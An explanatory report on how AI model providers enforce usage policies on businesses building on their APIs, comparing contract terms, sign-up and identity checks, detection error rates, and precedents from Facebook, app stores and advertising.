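# How well AI model providers can enforce usage limits on the businesses that build on their APIs

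## Providers, deployers and what enforcement has to do

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their AI models through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the models and receive answers. Businesses use that access to build customer-service chatbots, coding tools, tutoring apps and back-office programs. The seller sets a usage policy that lists forbidden and restricted uses, and reserves the right to cut off anyone who breaks it. Enforcement is everything the seller does to apply that policy, from refusing a customer at sign-up to closing an account years later. It is difficult because the seller deals with a business, while much of the conduct it wants to prevent takes place inside that business's product, among people the seller has never dealt with.

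### The chain of parties

A hypothetical homework app for secondary-school pupils involves three parties. A pupil photographs an algebra problem, and the app returns a worked explanation. The small company behind the app is the deployer. It has no model of its own, so it forwards the photograph to the provider, the company that runs the model, and displays the answer. The pupil is the end user, who has no account with the provider and may not know which model wrote the explanation.

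In 2023, Snap used OpenAI's technology to build My AI, a chatbot inside Snapchat. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, used My AI in its early 2024 report *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly* to distinguish third-party products from first-party ones such as ChatGPT, where the provider also controls the interface, the user accounts and the filters. The think tank expected most use of generative AI to come through third parties, and judged that they faced almost no safety requirements at the time.

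Often another company sits between the provider and the deployer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). A company that resells a model on its own infrastructure is a cloud host. If the homework company already rents its servers from Amazon, it can buy Anthropic's model, Claude, there too. *Request and Response*, a page of AWS's developer documentation, describes a request with much the same parts as one sent to Anthropic directly, except that it goes to Amazon's service. In May 2026 Anthropic also launched a version of its platform for which Amazon handles billing and login while Anthropic manages the infrastructure, so two deployers billed by Amazon may be sending their pupils' questions to different companies.

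Providers want deployers to serve outside users, and they sell API access for that purpose. OpenAI's 2025 services agreement gives customers the right to build the API into their own applications and offer them to end users. But OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) require prior review and approval if a business lets third parties reach the models directly, rather than only building the models into a product's features.

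### What an API call contains

The basic example request in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* contains only a model name, a limit on the answer's length, and a list of messages. Deployers can add images, such as the pupil's photograph, and a system prompt with standing instructions ("explain each step before giving the result"). The response contains the model's text, a code for why the model stopped, and a count of tokens, the fragments of text that providers bill for. If the model refuses, the response also includes the policy category behind the refusal.

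By default the API has no memory between calls, so the deployer resends the whole conversation each time. This helps anyone checking for misuse, since one request can contain an entire exchange. But the deployer assembles the transcript that the provider reads. Anthropic lets deployers write earlier "assistant" messages that no model produced, and nothing in the basic format proves that an end user typed the messages labeled "user".

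In *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (2020), Javadi, Cloete and colleagues at Cambridge listed what a provider could use to detect misuse: metadata such as the time, network address and size of a request; the request itself; the response; and any data the provider generates or derives while processing them. Providers that bill by use already have to count transactions, so they do some monitoring even when they aren't looking for misuse. Usage can be hard to interpret, because one customer may use an object-recognition service to run a warehouse and another may use it for video surveillance. A high rate of face-recognition requests might point to surveillance of a whole population, but Javadi and colleagues treated such patterns as grounds for a closer look, rarely as proof.

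Language model providers can see more than image services could, because deployers write their instructions in ordinary prose, but they still can't see most of the product. The provider can tell from the homework company's requests that somebody wants help with quadratic equations, but not how the company advertises the app, whether the app checks ages, or whether the pupil hands in the output as her own work.

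### What a usage policy covers

That last omission matters because OpenAI forbids academic dishonesty and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids submitting AI-assisted work without permission or attribution. The same explanation of an equation can be tutoring or cheating, depending on how someone uses it after it leaves the API.

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) defines these policies as legally binding and as prohibiting the use of a model for specific purposes. Klyman compared 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions, of which Anthropic had 69 and OpenAI 46. He distinguished these policies, which govern what people do with a model, from the rules a company trains into it. Training and filters govern what the model will produce, and they match the policy imperfectly, so a model may refuse something the policy allows or help with something it forbids.

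Anthropic's current policy covers everyone who submits inputs, including API businesses, customers who come through cloud hosts or authorised resellers, and the end users of products built on Claude. Some prohibitions, such as those on malware, weapons development and sexual material involving children, apply to all of them. Further duties depend on the use. A deployer whose product recommends a medical treatment or ranks job applicants must have a qualified person review the recommendation, and must tell the person affected that AI produced it. As a consumer chatbot, the homework helper must disclose that it is an AI, and because it serves minors it must also meet extra guidelines.

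A provider can look for a request for malware in the request's text, but it can't tell from that text whether a deployer has left out a disclosure or a human reviewer. The Center for American Progress similarly objected in 2024 that filters on a model's output do not stop a deployer from building a harmful application or hiding from users that they are talking to a machine. Klyman likewise wrote, in a post also titled *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, that enforcement over an API has to address forbidden services built on the model and mass generation, as well as single bad queries.

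Cloud hosts also have their own policies, which complicates enforcement. Klyman found that these did not exactly match the developers' policies, and that Amazon, which sold models from several developers, would have had to enforce several substantially different sets of rules. He saw little evidence in 2024 that hosts had built the tools or processes to do this.

### Four kinds of violator

The term "misuse by a deployer" covers people who have little in common, and a control that works on one of them may be useless or unfair when applied to another.

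Some deployers sell a product that is itself forbidden. For example, the homework company might drop tutoring and sell finished essays, promising that teachers will not notice. Filters and warnings to pupils would not fix this, because the business depends on the violation. The provider has to find out what the product is, by asking before it grants access or by inferring it from traffic and outside reports, and then end the relationship.

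An honest deployer with weak safeguards needs a different response. Its product is permitted, but the company may have forgotten to tell users they are talking to an AI, or never tested how its tutor responds when a fourteen-year-old asks about extreme dieting. It will probably fix the fault once told, so clear contract terms and free tools suit it better than a ban. In *Safety best practices*, OpenAI offers deployers a free moderation service and advises them to test their applications against hostile inputs. Klyman thought usage policies might well restrain corporate users, whose lawyers dislike risk, but doubted they would change the average individual's behavior much.

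Some end users will misbehave even when an honest deployer has taken reasonable care. OpenAI's *Safety checks* tells deployers to expect this, especially in products with a wide range of uses. For example, a pupil might ask a homework helper about making a toxin. If the provider knows only the deployer's account, it must either tolerate the pupil or cut off every other pupil as well. OpenAI's remedy is a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user, which the deployer can make by hashing an email address (scrambling it so that the code does not reveal it). OpenAI can then block one code and leave the rest of the app running. However, the identifier is optional, and blocking it achieves little unless the deployer stops the pupil from registering again, which OpenAI asks deployers to do.

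The last group is impostors, who may sign up as a fake business or use a stolen API key, the secret string that identifies a deployer's account. Identity and payment checks can obstruct fake businesses, but they do nothing against a stolen key, because the account belongs to a real company that may have passed every check. Banning that account punishes the victim, whereas detecting unusual use quickly and replacing the key helps. Anthropic also forbids using stolen payment methods, opening new accounts to get around a ban, and reselling access to Claude without authorisation.

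These distinctions are easier to define than to apply to a log of requests. A seller of forbidden essays can claim to run an honest tutoring service with a few dishonest pupils, and the provider may not be able to disprove this from the requests, because the deployer composes the transcript.

### Measuring mistakes

Any system that looks for violators will miss some and accuse some innocent customers. Four measures describe these errors, and a hypothetical example shows how much they can differ. Suppose a provider has 10,000 deployer accounts, of which 100 break its policy. It runs a classifier, a program that scores how likely a prompt, output or account is to break a rule.

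The classifier flags 60 of the 100 violators, so its recall, the share of real violations that it flags, is 60%. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 legitimate accounts, so its false-positive rate, the share of legitimate items that it wrongly flags, is 1%. Only 60 of the 159 flagged accounts are violators, so its precision, the share of flags that are real violations, is about 38%. Precision is low because violations are so rare that even a small false-positive rate can produce more false flags than correct ones.

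Suppose the provider now suspends all 159 accounts, 40 appeal and 20 win. The overturn rate, the share of appeals that reverse the sanction, is 50%. This differs from the share of suspensions that were wrong, which is 62% (99 of 159). Even if all 20 successful appeals came from legitimate businesses, 79 other legitimate businesses remain suspended because they lost or never appealed. A low overturn rate can mean accurate decisions or a poor appeals process.

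### A simple model of the stages

Detection is one step among several, and a rough formula helps to keep the others in view:

share of violating use stopped = c × d × a × (1 − r)

Here c is the share of violating traffic that some detector can inspect. It falls below 1 when, for example, a customer has zero data retention, meaning nobody keeps prompts and outputs after processing. The detector's recall, d, is the share of inspectable violations it catches, measured by volume of traffic. The share of those detections that lead to a sanction is a, and r is the share of sanctioned use that resumes elsewhere, under a new account or through another seller.

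Suppose c = 0.8, d = 0.6, a = 0.7 and r = 0.5. These values are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates. Of 1,000 violating requests, a detector can inspect 800 and catches 480, and 336 of those lead to sanctions. Half of that use comes back, so enforcement stops only 168 requests, or about 17%, even though no single stage looks disastrous.

By this formula, preventing every return would help more than perfect detection. With the other values unchanged, it would raise the result from 17% to 34%, while a perfect detector would raise it to 28%. As long as half of the sanctioned use resumes, the total cannot exceed 50%, whatever else improves. The values will also differ between kinds of violator. An honest deployer that fixes its safeguards after a warning has an r near zero, while a professional seller of forbidden essays has a strong incentive to return.

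The formula does not include precision, but low precision lowers a because staff who know that most flags are wrong will hesitate to act on them. A provider could raise a immediately by suspending every flagged account, and the formula's result would improve even as legitimate businesses lost their service. The formula therefore has to be read alongside the error measures.

The formula leaves out refusing violators at sign-up and blocking single requests in real time, both of which can stop misuse without any sanction. Anthropic states that running into a real-time block does not by itself indicate a violation, so a blocked request may never lead to a case against anyone. A provider that scored 17% on the formula might therefore be preventing much more misuse than that figure suggests. The formula also ignores deterrence and the harm done before a sanction is imposed.

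### Why app stores and advertising are relevant

Outsiders have had little information to estimate these values for AI providers. In a 2023 survey that Klyman describes, only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies. Companies that run app stores and online advertising systems have a longer record. They also police businesses that pay them, so they too may be tempted to go easy on profitable accounts, and they also get applicants who use false names. Social media companies have experience with content and appeals, although most of their users pay nothing.

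App stores, advertising companies and model providers differ mainly in what they can examine. An app store reviewer can install a homework helper, read its description, look for the AI disclosure and see whether it promises undetectable essays. An advertising company can examine the finished advertisement, while a model provider sees the requests sent to its API. OpenAI's approach used to be closer to that of the stores. It required developers to register their applications until November 2022, when it replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring, according to the change log in its usage policies. A provider that doesn't review the product can still observe its continuing use, request by request, where it has access to the requests, which a store reviewer usually cannot do. Figures from stores and advertising companies are therefore a better guide to how companies sanction paying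 customers, and how those customers return, than to how much misuse a model provider will detect.

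## What the contract requires of deployers

A deployer accepts the provider's rules before it sends its first request. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the main document for Claude, adds the usage policy, a list of supported countries and extra rules for particular services to the contract. OpenAI divides its rules among a services agreement, its usage policies and its *Service terms* (2026). A company building on Google's Gemini model accepts the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), Google's older general API terms, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024).

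These duties still apply to customers who buy through an intermediary. Anthropic holds US government customers who buy through a reseller, and those customers' users, to the same usage policy. But it may see less of what customers do when they buy this way. Under its March 2024 terms for Claude on Google's cloud, Anthropic monitored compliance using usage data, such as the volume of a customer's requests, but did not receive prompts or outputs (Anthropic, 2024).

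### Which products the terms allow

All three companies ban many of the same uses outright, including malware, fraud, sexual material involving children, and help with terrorism or self-harm. They differ more over products that are risky but legitimate, such as the hypothetical homework app.

Google would not allow the app, because its Gemini API terms prohibit any product directed at people under 18 or likely to be accessed by them. OpenAI's 2025 services agreement allowed minors to use its services with the consent of a parent or guardian, and its current usage policies also prohibit, for example, promoting unhealthy dieting to minors or engaging them in sexual or violent roleplay. Anthropic allows the app if the company follows its guidelines for products serving minors. A company that switches its tutor from Claude to Gemini could therefore break Google's terms even if pupils see exactly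 the same app.

Rules for medical products vary in a similar way. Google forbids using the Gemini API in clinical practice or to provide medical advice. OpenAI forbids tools that give tailored advice requiring a license unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic allows an app to recommend a change in a patient's dose if a qualified person with authority to alter the recommendation reviews it before the patient receives it.

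Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all require human involvement in some decisions about people's jobs, loans or housing, but their rules cover different decisions. Google prohibits automated decisions in these areas that materially harm someone's rights without human supervision. OpenAI's rule covers high-stakes actions whether they help or hurt the person. Anthropic waives human review for a few wholly favorable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim, where the law permits. In its 2025 *Usage Policy Update*, Anthropic explained that its high-risk requirements applied only to consumer-facing outputs, not to dealings between businesses. Its current policy applies them to anyone who uses the model for a listed kind of recommendation, so a deployer selling résumé-ranking software to employers can no longer rely on the exemption for dealings between businesses.

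Disclosure rules vary more between providers. Anthropic requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI, either at the start of each session or in the interface, although the deployer need not name Claude. Google prohibits passing off generated content as solely human work in order to deceive. This rule is narrower because a chatbot can stay silent about being AI without making that claim. OpenAI bans deceit and impersonation in general, and explicitly requires deployers of one product, which makes synthetic voices from text prompts, to clearly disclose that the speech is AI-generated.

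These lists have changed considerably since Klyman surveyed 30 developers in 2024, so the survey's counts are best read as a record of early policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI prohibited political campaigning then. OpenAI still does, while Anthropic now focuses on deception, such as automated calls to voters that hide their artificial origin. Both companies have also added explicit rules on eating disorders, which neither had at the time.

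### End users, resale and suspension

The table compares the clauses that give a provider some control over a deployer. The OpenAI column follows the 2025 services agreement. A newer version took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. OpenAI's version for US government customers (2026), approved that April, has the same ban on resale and the same responsibility for end users, so at least those two clauses are probably still in the standard agreement. The Google column relies mostly on Google's general API terms (2021), which still apply to Gemini.

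| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| End users | Deployer and its users may use the service only in line with the usage policy | Deployer must not permit end users to break OpenAI's policies | Deployer must require end users to comply, and must not knowingly enable violations |
| Resale | Only with Anthropic's express approval | No resale or lease of account access, and no trade in API keys | No sublicensing, and no product that works much like the API itself |
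| Checks on the deployer | Deployer must answer reasonable requests for information | Deployer must keep its account information accurate | Google may monitor use, and may access and use the deployer's product |
| Suspension | On reasonable belief that the deployer or any user is breaking the rules | For a violation, a legal requirement or a security emergency | On reasonable belief of a violation, without notice |
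| Lawsuits by outsiders | Deployer covers claims over its users' violations | Deployer covers claims related to its application | Business deployers cover claims over their own or their end users' misuse |

The first row contains flow-down clauses, which make the deployer impose the provider's rules on its own users. They are necessary because the pupil using the homework app has no contract with the provider. Anthropic's usage policy covers end users too, but Anthropic would have difficulty suing a pupil for breach of contract. It can hold the homework company responsible instead.

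The wording affects how much the deployer has promised. Under Google's clause, a company that puts the rules in its own terms of service and doesn't knowingly help anyone break them has a good argument that it has met its obligation. Under OpenAI's stricter service terms, the customer "will ensure that its End Users only" use the API as the documentation provides. A deployer that promises to ensure something can be in breach when a user misbehaves, even if it took every reasonable precaution. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* similarly require the customer to ensure that its end users use those products only for evaluation and testing, unless Google permits otherwise.

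Clauses that restrict resale protect the provider's revenue and keep the chain of responsibility short. If the homework company sold raw access to twenty other businesses, the provider would see twenty unrelated kinds of traffic on one account, and its usage limits would bind those businesses only through a second set of contracts that it had never read. Each provider allows some approved intermediaries, but unapproved ones also operate.

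All three can suspend service without first proving a breach to anyone outside the company. Anthropic needs only a reasonable belief, commits to reasonable efforts to give written notice, and accepts no liability for the customer's losses. It can also end the contract for convenience, without any breach, on 30 days' notice. OpenAI's 2025 agreement has a more graduated procedure. When an end user breaks the rules, OpenAI can ask the deployer to close that user's account and can step in if the deployer does not. If someone can tell the users apart, this is a proportionate remedy for an honest deployer with a few bad users.

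### Required and recommended safeguards

Providers tell deployers what they must achieve and leave most of the methods open, but a few steps are compulsory. Besides human review and disclosure in the cases above, Anthropic requires deployers to warn users that the model's factual statements may be false and need independent checking. Google forbids attempts to bypass its protective filters and may require approval for applications that loosen the adjustable safety settings.

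Most of the controls that would catch a misbehaving end user are optional. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* suggests that deployers require users to register, keep an identifier for each API call, limit users to a fixed set of prompts, turn on extra safety filters, and set up human review of flagged prompts. It also suggests that they warn, throttle or suspend repeat offenders. Deployers can choose whether to pass user identifiers to Anthropic. A company with a homework app could skip all of these measures and still comply, as long as no pupil misused the app. If a pupil did, the company would be answerable for the misuse and might have no record of who was responsible.

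OpenAI gives API customers a financial reason to use optional safeguards. It promises to protect them against claims that the model's output infringes someone's copyright or other intellectual property. Under its service terms, customers lose that protection if they or their users disabled, ignored or did not use the relevant filtering and safety features. The condition applies only to intellectual property claims, but providers could use the same approach to reward other safeguards. It would work best on established companies whose lawyers care about such protection.

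### Whether a provider can audit a deployer

Many commercial contracts include an audit right, which lets one party examine the other's records, systems or premises. Google comes closest to having one, because its general terms let it monitor use of its APIs to verify compliance, which may include accessing and using the deployer's product. The deployer may not interfere, and Google may use technical means to overcome interference. A Google employee could therefore open a homework app, sign in as a pupil, and look for the age limit. But the clause does not mention internal records, so it would not obviously let Google read a résumé-ranking company's files to check whether a human reviewed each rejection.

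Anthropic's customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for information in support of the usage policy, including requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. Refusing to answer would be a breach for which Anthropic may suspend the account. A dishonest deployer can answer falsely, and the commercial terms give Anthropic no way to inspect the product or the files behind the answer.

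Under the audit clause in the 2025 OpenAI agreement, customers can ask once a year for the latest independent audit report on OpenAI's security, but the clause doesn't let OpenAI audit customers. This reflects the bargaining position of large business customers, who wanted assurance about their data and would have been hard to persuade to let OpenAI search their systems.

### What a contract can do without monitoring

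These terms benefit even a provider that never monitors its traffic, because they settle in advance who pays when things go wrong. If the homework app helps a pupil harass a classmate, in breach of the usage policy, and the classmate's family sues Anthropic, the homework company must defend Anthropic and pay any judgment. The usual limit on liability does not apply to this obligation, but a small startup may have too little money to meet it.

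The contract terms also give a provider grounds to cut off a deployer. When a journalist or a parent reports a product, the provider can cite a rule the deployer accepted and act the same day. Anthropic and Google both specify that failing to act on a breach at once does not waive their right to act on it later.

A provider can also sue the deployer, though the damages are small. Anthropic caps each side's ordinary liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A deployer that spends $500 a month would owe at most $6,000, which wouldn't cover the provider's legal fees. OpenAI's 2025 agreement had a similar cap, with exceptions that included gross negligence and willful misconduct. Anthropic sends most disputes to private arbitration but can still ask a court to order the deployer to stop. Against a reseller or a company copying its model, that order may be more valuable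 than damages.

Some deployers will obey without any of this, and Klyman thought most companies might. That is plausible for a bank with a compliance department, but it is little evidence of how a seller of forbidden essays will behave, who has signed the same terms and already decided to break them.

Anthropic's customers must promptly report a compromised account, but the commercial terms don't require them to report their own violations or those of their users. The provider has to find out about a violation some other way before it can use any of the remedies described above.

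### Apparent breaches in open-source projects

*Machine Learning in the Wild* (Arshid, Bifolco and colleagues, 2026) provides rare evidence on how often developers ignore terms like these. It draws on open-source projects, because outsiders can read their code and see what a program does with a model's answer.

The researchers began with 16 keywords for areas that the European Union's AI Act treats as high-risk, such as healthcare, finance and autonomous driving. They searched GitHub, the code-hosting site, under related topic labels and found 12,523 projects written mainly in Python. They kept the 173 that depended on a popular software library for running AI models, then read the code by hand to find where a model's output led to a decision. In 45 projects this happened automatically, including one that sent a model's output straight to a vehicle's throttle and brakes. Of those 45, 36 had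 no human step in the software.

Arshid and colleagues then compared the 45 projects with each model's terms and judged that 25, or about 56%, potentially violated them. Fourteen of the 25 used OpenAI's GPT models, and in most of these the potential violation was automating a high-stakes decision without human review. Five used Google's Gemini, and the rest used models such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

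The 56% is not a violation rate for deployers in general, because the sample was built to contain risky uses and the 45 projects were then selected for making automated decisions. The 25 projects are 14% of all 173. Many open-source projects are also demonstrations or student work that may never have had a user. Human review may also leave no trace in the code, for example if a doctor checks every result outside the software. Arshid and colleagues acknowledge that human oversight could happen during use and that their findings may not hold for commercial applications.

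Some of the paper's legal readings are debatable. For Gemini, it relies on a sentence advising against reliance on the service for medical, legal or financial advice. Google places that sentence among the disclaimers that limit its own responsibility, not among its restrictions on use. A medical project might still break Google's separate ban on medical advice, but a financial one might break nothing. The paper also says that all the potential violations involved proprietary models, although developers can download Llama, Qwen and Google's Gemma and run them on their own machines. No API provider could have stopped the projects that used those models. Only the GPT and Gemini projects, at most 19, bear on enforcement over an API.

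The researchers detected the lack of human review by reading source code. Commercial deployers keep their source code private, and a provider cannot reconstruct it from API requests.

### Facebook and the written assurance

Facebook had this problem with outside developers a decade earlier. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, used a personality quiz on Facebook's platform to collect data about the people who took it and their friends. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, even though he had accepted Facebook's rules, which did not allow the transfer.

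The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged in a July 2019 complaint that Facebook did not screen developers or their apps before giving them access to users' data. According to the complaint, Facebook had developers agree to its policies when they registered, and dealt with violations it learned of afterwards. The FTC also alleged that the consequences of a violation varied with the developer's commercial value to Facebook.

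When the *Guardian* reported the transfer in December 2015, Facebook removed the app. The company said in a March 2018 statement that it had also demanded and received certifications from Kogan and those he had given the data to that they had destroyed it. Facebook did not suspend Cambridge Analytica until that month, after new reports that some of the data still existed. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, fined Facebook £500,000 that October. It found that Facebook had failed to make suitable checks on apps and developers, and had not done enough after discovering the misuse to make sure the data was gone. Facebook later settled the case without admitting liability.

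The FTC's 2019 order, which came with a $5 billion penalty, kept the written assurance but added checks. Developers covered by the order must certify every year that they comply with Facebook's terms and state why they want each type of data. Facebook must deny access to those who fail to certify. It must also monitor developers through manual reviews, automated scans, and audits or other testing at least once a year. It must base its sanctions on factors such as the severity of the violation and the developer's record, so that a valuable partner gets no special treatment.

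AI providers take a deployer's word for much of what happens inside its product, as Facebook did with app developers before 2019. But they can respond to a breach more effectively. Kogan needed the data only once, and Facebook could not retrieve it from his servers. A deployer needs the model again for each request, so a provider can cut off access. To do so, the provider must first discover the breach, and it still cannot undo what the deployer has already done with earlier answers.

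### A customer strong enough to contest the terms

Most deployers accept the standard terms or go elsewhere. Klyman pointed out in 2024 that some companies could negotiate private exceptions, while regulators and the public would assume that the published policy still described how the model was used. One such negotiation became public in early 2026, when the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for all lawful purposes.

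Anthropic was willing to support most military work but refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human, and that the law did not yet account for what AI could do with data the government can buy. The department replied that it did not intend to do either, but it objected to the limits on principle, saying that it would obey the law and that no supplier should dictate its operational decisions.

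On February 27, 2026, about an hour before the department's deadline for Anthropic to agree, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. After the deadline passed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same night. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, and the contract tied the limits on autonomous weapons to existing law and department policy. OpenAI also kept practical controls, since it would run the models on its own cloud deployment, with its own safety systems and security-cleared staff involved. Within days, after criticism that the wording was too loose, it added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of US persons.

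Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation made under procurement law.

As of late November 2026, the companies' published rules allow special terms for some customers. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions to the mission and legal authority of certain government customers if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. National security, intelligence and law enforcement uses require OpenAI's review and approval, and approved customers must follow principles on human judgment in the use of force and on mass domestic surveillance. Either company's ability to detect a breach by such a customer depends on how much of the customer's use it can see, and a military customer has strong reasons to show it very little.

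## Checks before access is granted

Before issuing an API key, an AI provider can choose to require only an email address and a payment card, or to admit only companies it has selected. Providers do both, but they reserve the demanding checks mostly for their most capable models. A developer who wants to build a homework helper or a talking toy faces very few of these checks.

### An email address and a payment card

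Almost anyone can provide an email address and a payment card, including most violators. An email address is free. A card lets the provider notice when several accounts use the same one, but it is poor proof of identity because it may be stolen. According to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026), the company prevented fraudulent purchases with more than 5.4 million stolen cards in 2025.

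The card check keeps out careless impostors and takes an honest developer a couple of minutes. It doesn't stop a professional seller of finished essays, who has a valid card, or a homework company that has never tested its AI tutor. Some providers also set a low spending limit on new accounts and raise it as the customer pays its bills. This caps how much a thief can spend on a stolen card before the cardholder complains, but it doesn't keep anyone out.

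### Asking what the customer plans to build

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested the large providers for a March 2026 report by R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich, *How AI models not for kids are ending up in toys*. Most of them did not ask what the product was or who would use it. Providers could ask this with one more box on the form, which would take an honest customer perhaps a minute to fill in.

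PIRG signed up for developer access with OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. Only Anthropic asked how PIRG intended to use its models and whether the planned product was for minors, according to Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. The other four asked only for basic information such as an email address and a card number. PIRG then built a chatbot simulating an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. The three were Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, NBC News Clone's reworded copy of an NBC News story. Anthropic's questions therefore did not prevent PIRG from building the bear.

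It is less clear whether the sign-up checks should have blocked PIRG, since Anthropic and OpenAI could permit a talking bear. Google bans products for minors but never asked about them at sign-up, so its failure is the clearest of the three. PIRG also spent only a few minutes building a simulated bear, and no child used it, so the test could not show whether a provider would have noticed a real toy after months of conversations with five-year-olds.

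PIRG found more than 20 toys already on sale whose sellers claimed to use OpenAI's models, and five whose sellers claimed to use Google's. Some sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products or claimed to use both companies' systems, so not all of the claims are reliable.

OpenAI replied that all developers must follow its strict policies on minors, that it acts against developers it finds breaking those policies, and that it runs classifiers to help prevent harm. This defense depends on what OpenAI can detect after a toy is in use, and the company did not explain why the sign-up form leaves the question out. Anthropic said that its own users must be over 18, and that developers must tell their users the product uses AI and add safeguards suited to their ages. Google and xAI did not respond to NBC's request for comment.

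The omission matters more because of OpenAI's privacy rules for children. OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* tells deployers who serve minors to add safeguards, and makes them solely responsible for legal compliance. Deployers must also arrange zero data retention before they process the personal data of children under 13. This protects the children's privacy but leaves OpenAI with no stored conversations to examine if a parent complains.

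Cross told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who said they were making a product for children. A provider with such a list could send those customers its guidelines, watch their accounts more closely and buy the toy when it came out. This would help most with honest deployers that have weak safeguards, since they would answer truthfully and probably follow the advice. But they would have to be shown the question. NBC found that Anthropic's extra guidelines on minors never appeared to developers who registered as individuals rather than as organisations, and a one-person toy business could easily register as an individual.

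Asking customers what they will use the API for won't stop those who lie, but it lets the provider compare the stated purpose with the later traffic. If an account opened for "algebra tutoring" is used every night to write 2,000-word history essays, the mismatch justifies a closer look even when each request is innocent by itself. A stated purpose would also help the provider tell apart the warehouse and the surveillance operation in Javadi and colleagues' example.

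A better form would hardly satisfy Park (2026), PIRG's president, who objected to AI companies handing child safety to outside firms the public knows nothing about. Finding out who those firms are requires a stronger check than a form.

### Verifying a person or a company

Know-your-customer checks, which banks have long had to carry out, verify who a customer is and sometimes what they plan to do. Individuals usually have to provide a government identity document, often with a photograph of their face. Companies may have to provide their registration details and an address.

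In April 2025, OpenAI introduced an identity check for organisations that wanted access to some of its more advanced models. Someone at the organisation has to present a government-issued ID from a supported country, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it added the check because a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its policies. The 90-day rule is a bigger obstacle to a banned customer than the ID itself, because it slows down opening a string of accounts.

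Apple checks everyone who wants to publish in its store. Developers normally pay $99 a year, and companies must provide a D-U-N-S number, a business identifier that lets Apple look them up. In 2025 Apple rejected more than 138,000 developer enrolments, while over 306,000 new developers joined the store. Apple describes the rejected enrolments as fraudulent based on its own screening, so the figure doesn't measure how often it was right.

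Identity verification works mainly against impostors. A properly registered company would pass even if it planned to break the provider's rules by selling essays to students, and a thief with a stolen API key would be using an account that had already passed. Verification does make these other violators easier to sue, and it may discourage those who would rather stay anonymous. Honest customers have to hand over personal documents and wait for an answer, and some can't pass at all, for example because they live in an unsupported country or haven't yet registered their startup.

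Meta has measured how verifying advertisers affects fraud but did not publish the results. Reuters reported them in December 2025 from internal documents, in articles collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. A customer needed only a user account to buy most ads on Facebook or Instagram, and Meta might never check the name and birthdate on it. After Taiwan and Singapore required verification, scam ads there immediately fell by as much as 29%, according to Meta's tests. In Taiwan, unverified advertisers had produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who submitted their details. Part of that gap may exist because honest businesses are more willing to identify themselves.

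Taiwan's digital ministry reported much larger falls over a year, of 96% for investment scam ads and 94% for impersonation scam ads. But Taiwan also built an AI system to scan Meta's ads, opened a portal for public reports and, according to Meta's staff, threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. The ministry's figures measure the combined effect of the campaign, so Meta's 29% is the better guide to the effect of verification alone.

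Some of the fraud also moved abroad. Many scammers advertise in several countries at once, and when Meta could not show an unverified advertiser's ads in Taiwan, its system showed them more often in the advertiser's other markets. Meta recovered much of the lost revenue this way. Its staff concluded that verifying advertisers in only some countries would largely move scams to the others.

Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion. It also expected to lose up to 4.8% of its revenue by blocking those who remained unverified. Based on its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that would be as much as $7.9 billion, or about four times the cost of the checks. A company that verifies advertisers for Google told Meta the price would be at least $20 per advertiser.

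According to the documents, Meta decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, disputed that Meta had tried to stall regulation. He said verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside more effective tools, and that the vendor's process took too long. He also said 70% of Meta's revenue already came from advertisers it considered verified. Google announced in 2020 that it would phase in verification for all advertisers, and said in 2025 that it had covered more than 90% of them.

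Advertisers can pass verification and still break the rules. In 2024 Meta verified a new group of Chinese advertising agencies, whose ads were worth $240 million on an annual basis, and found that half of that advertising broke its safety rules. Consultants hired by Meta reported that people in the Chinese market used AI to generate fake documents in case Meta tried to check an advertiser. One Chinese company, Beijing Tengze, was among Meta's 200 largest advertisers in the world. When Reuters journalists went to its listed address, they found a residential street in a mountain town where the address did not exist.

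These findings apply only roughly to AI providers, because scam advertising is far more common than API misuse is likely to be. When violators are rare, most checks fall on legitimate customers. For the hypothetical provider with 10,000 deployers and 100 violators, checking every deployer at $20 each would cost $200,000. If the checks removed 29 violators, using Meta's percentage for illustration, the provider would pay about $6,900 for each one. If the checks also put off 2% of legitimate customers, the provider would lose 198 of them, nearly seven for every violator removed.

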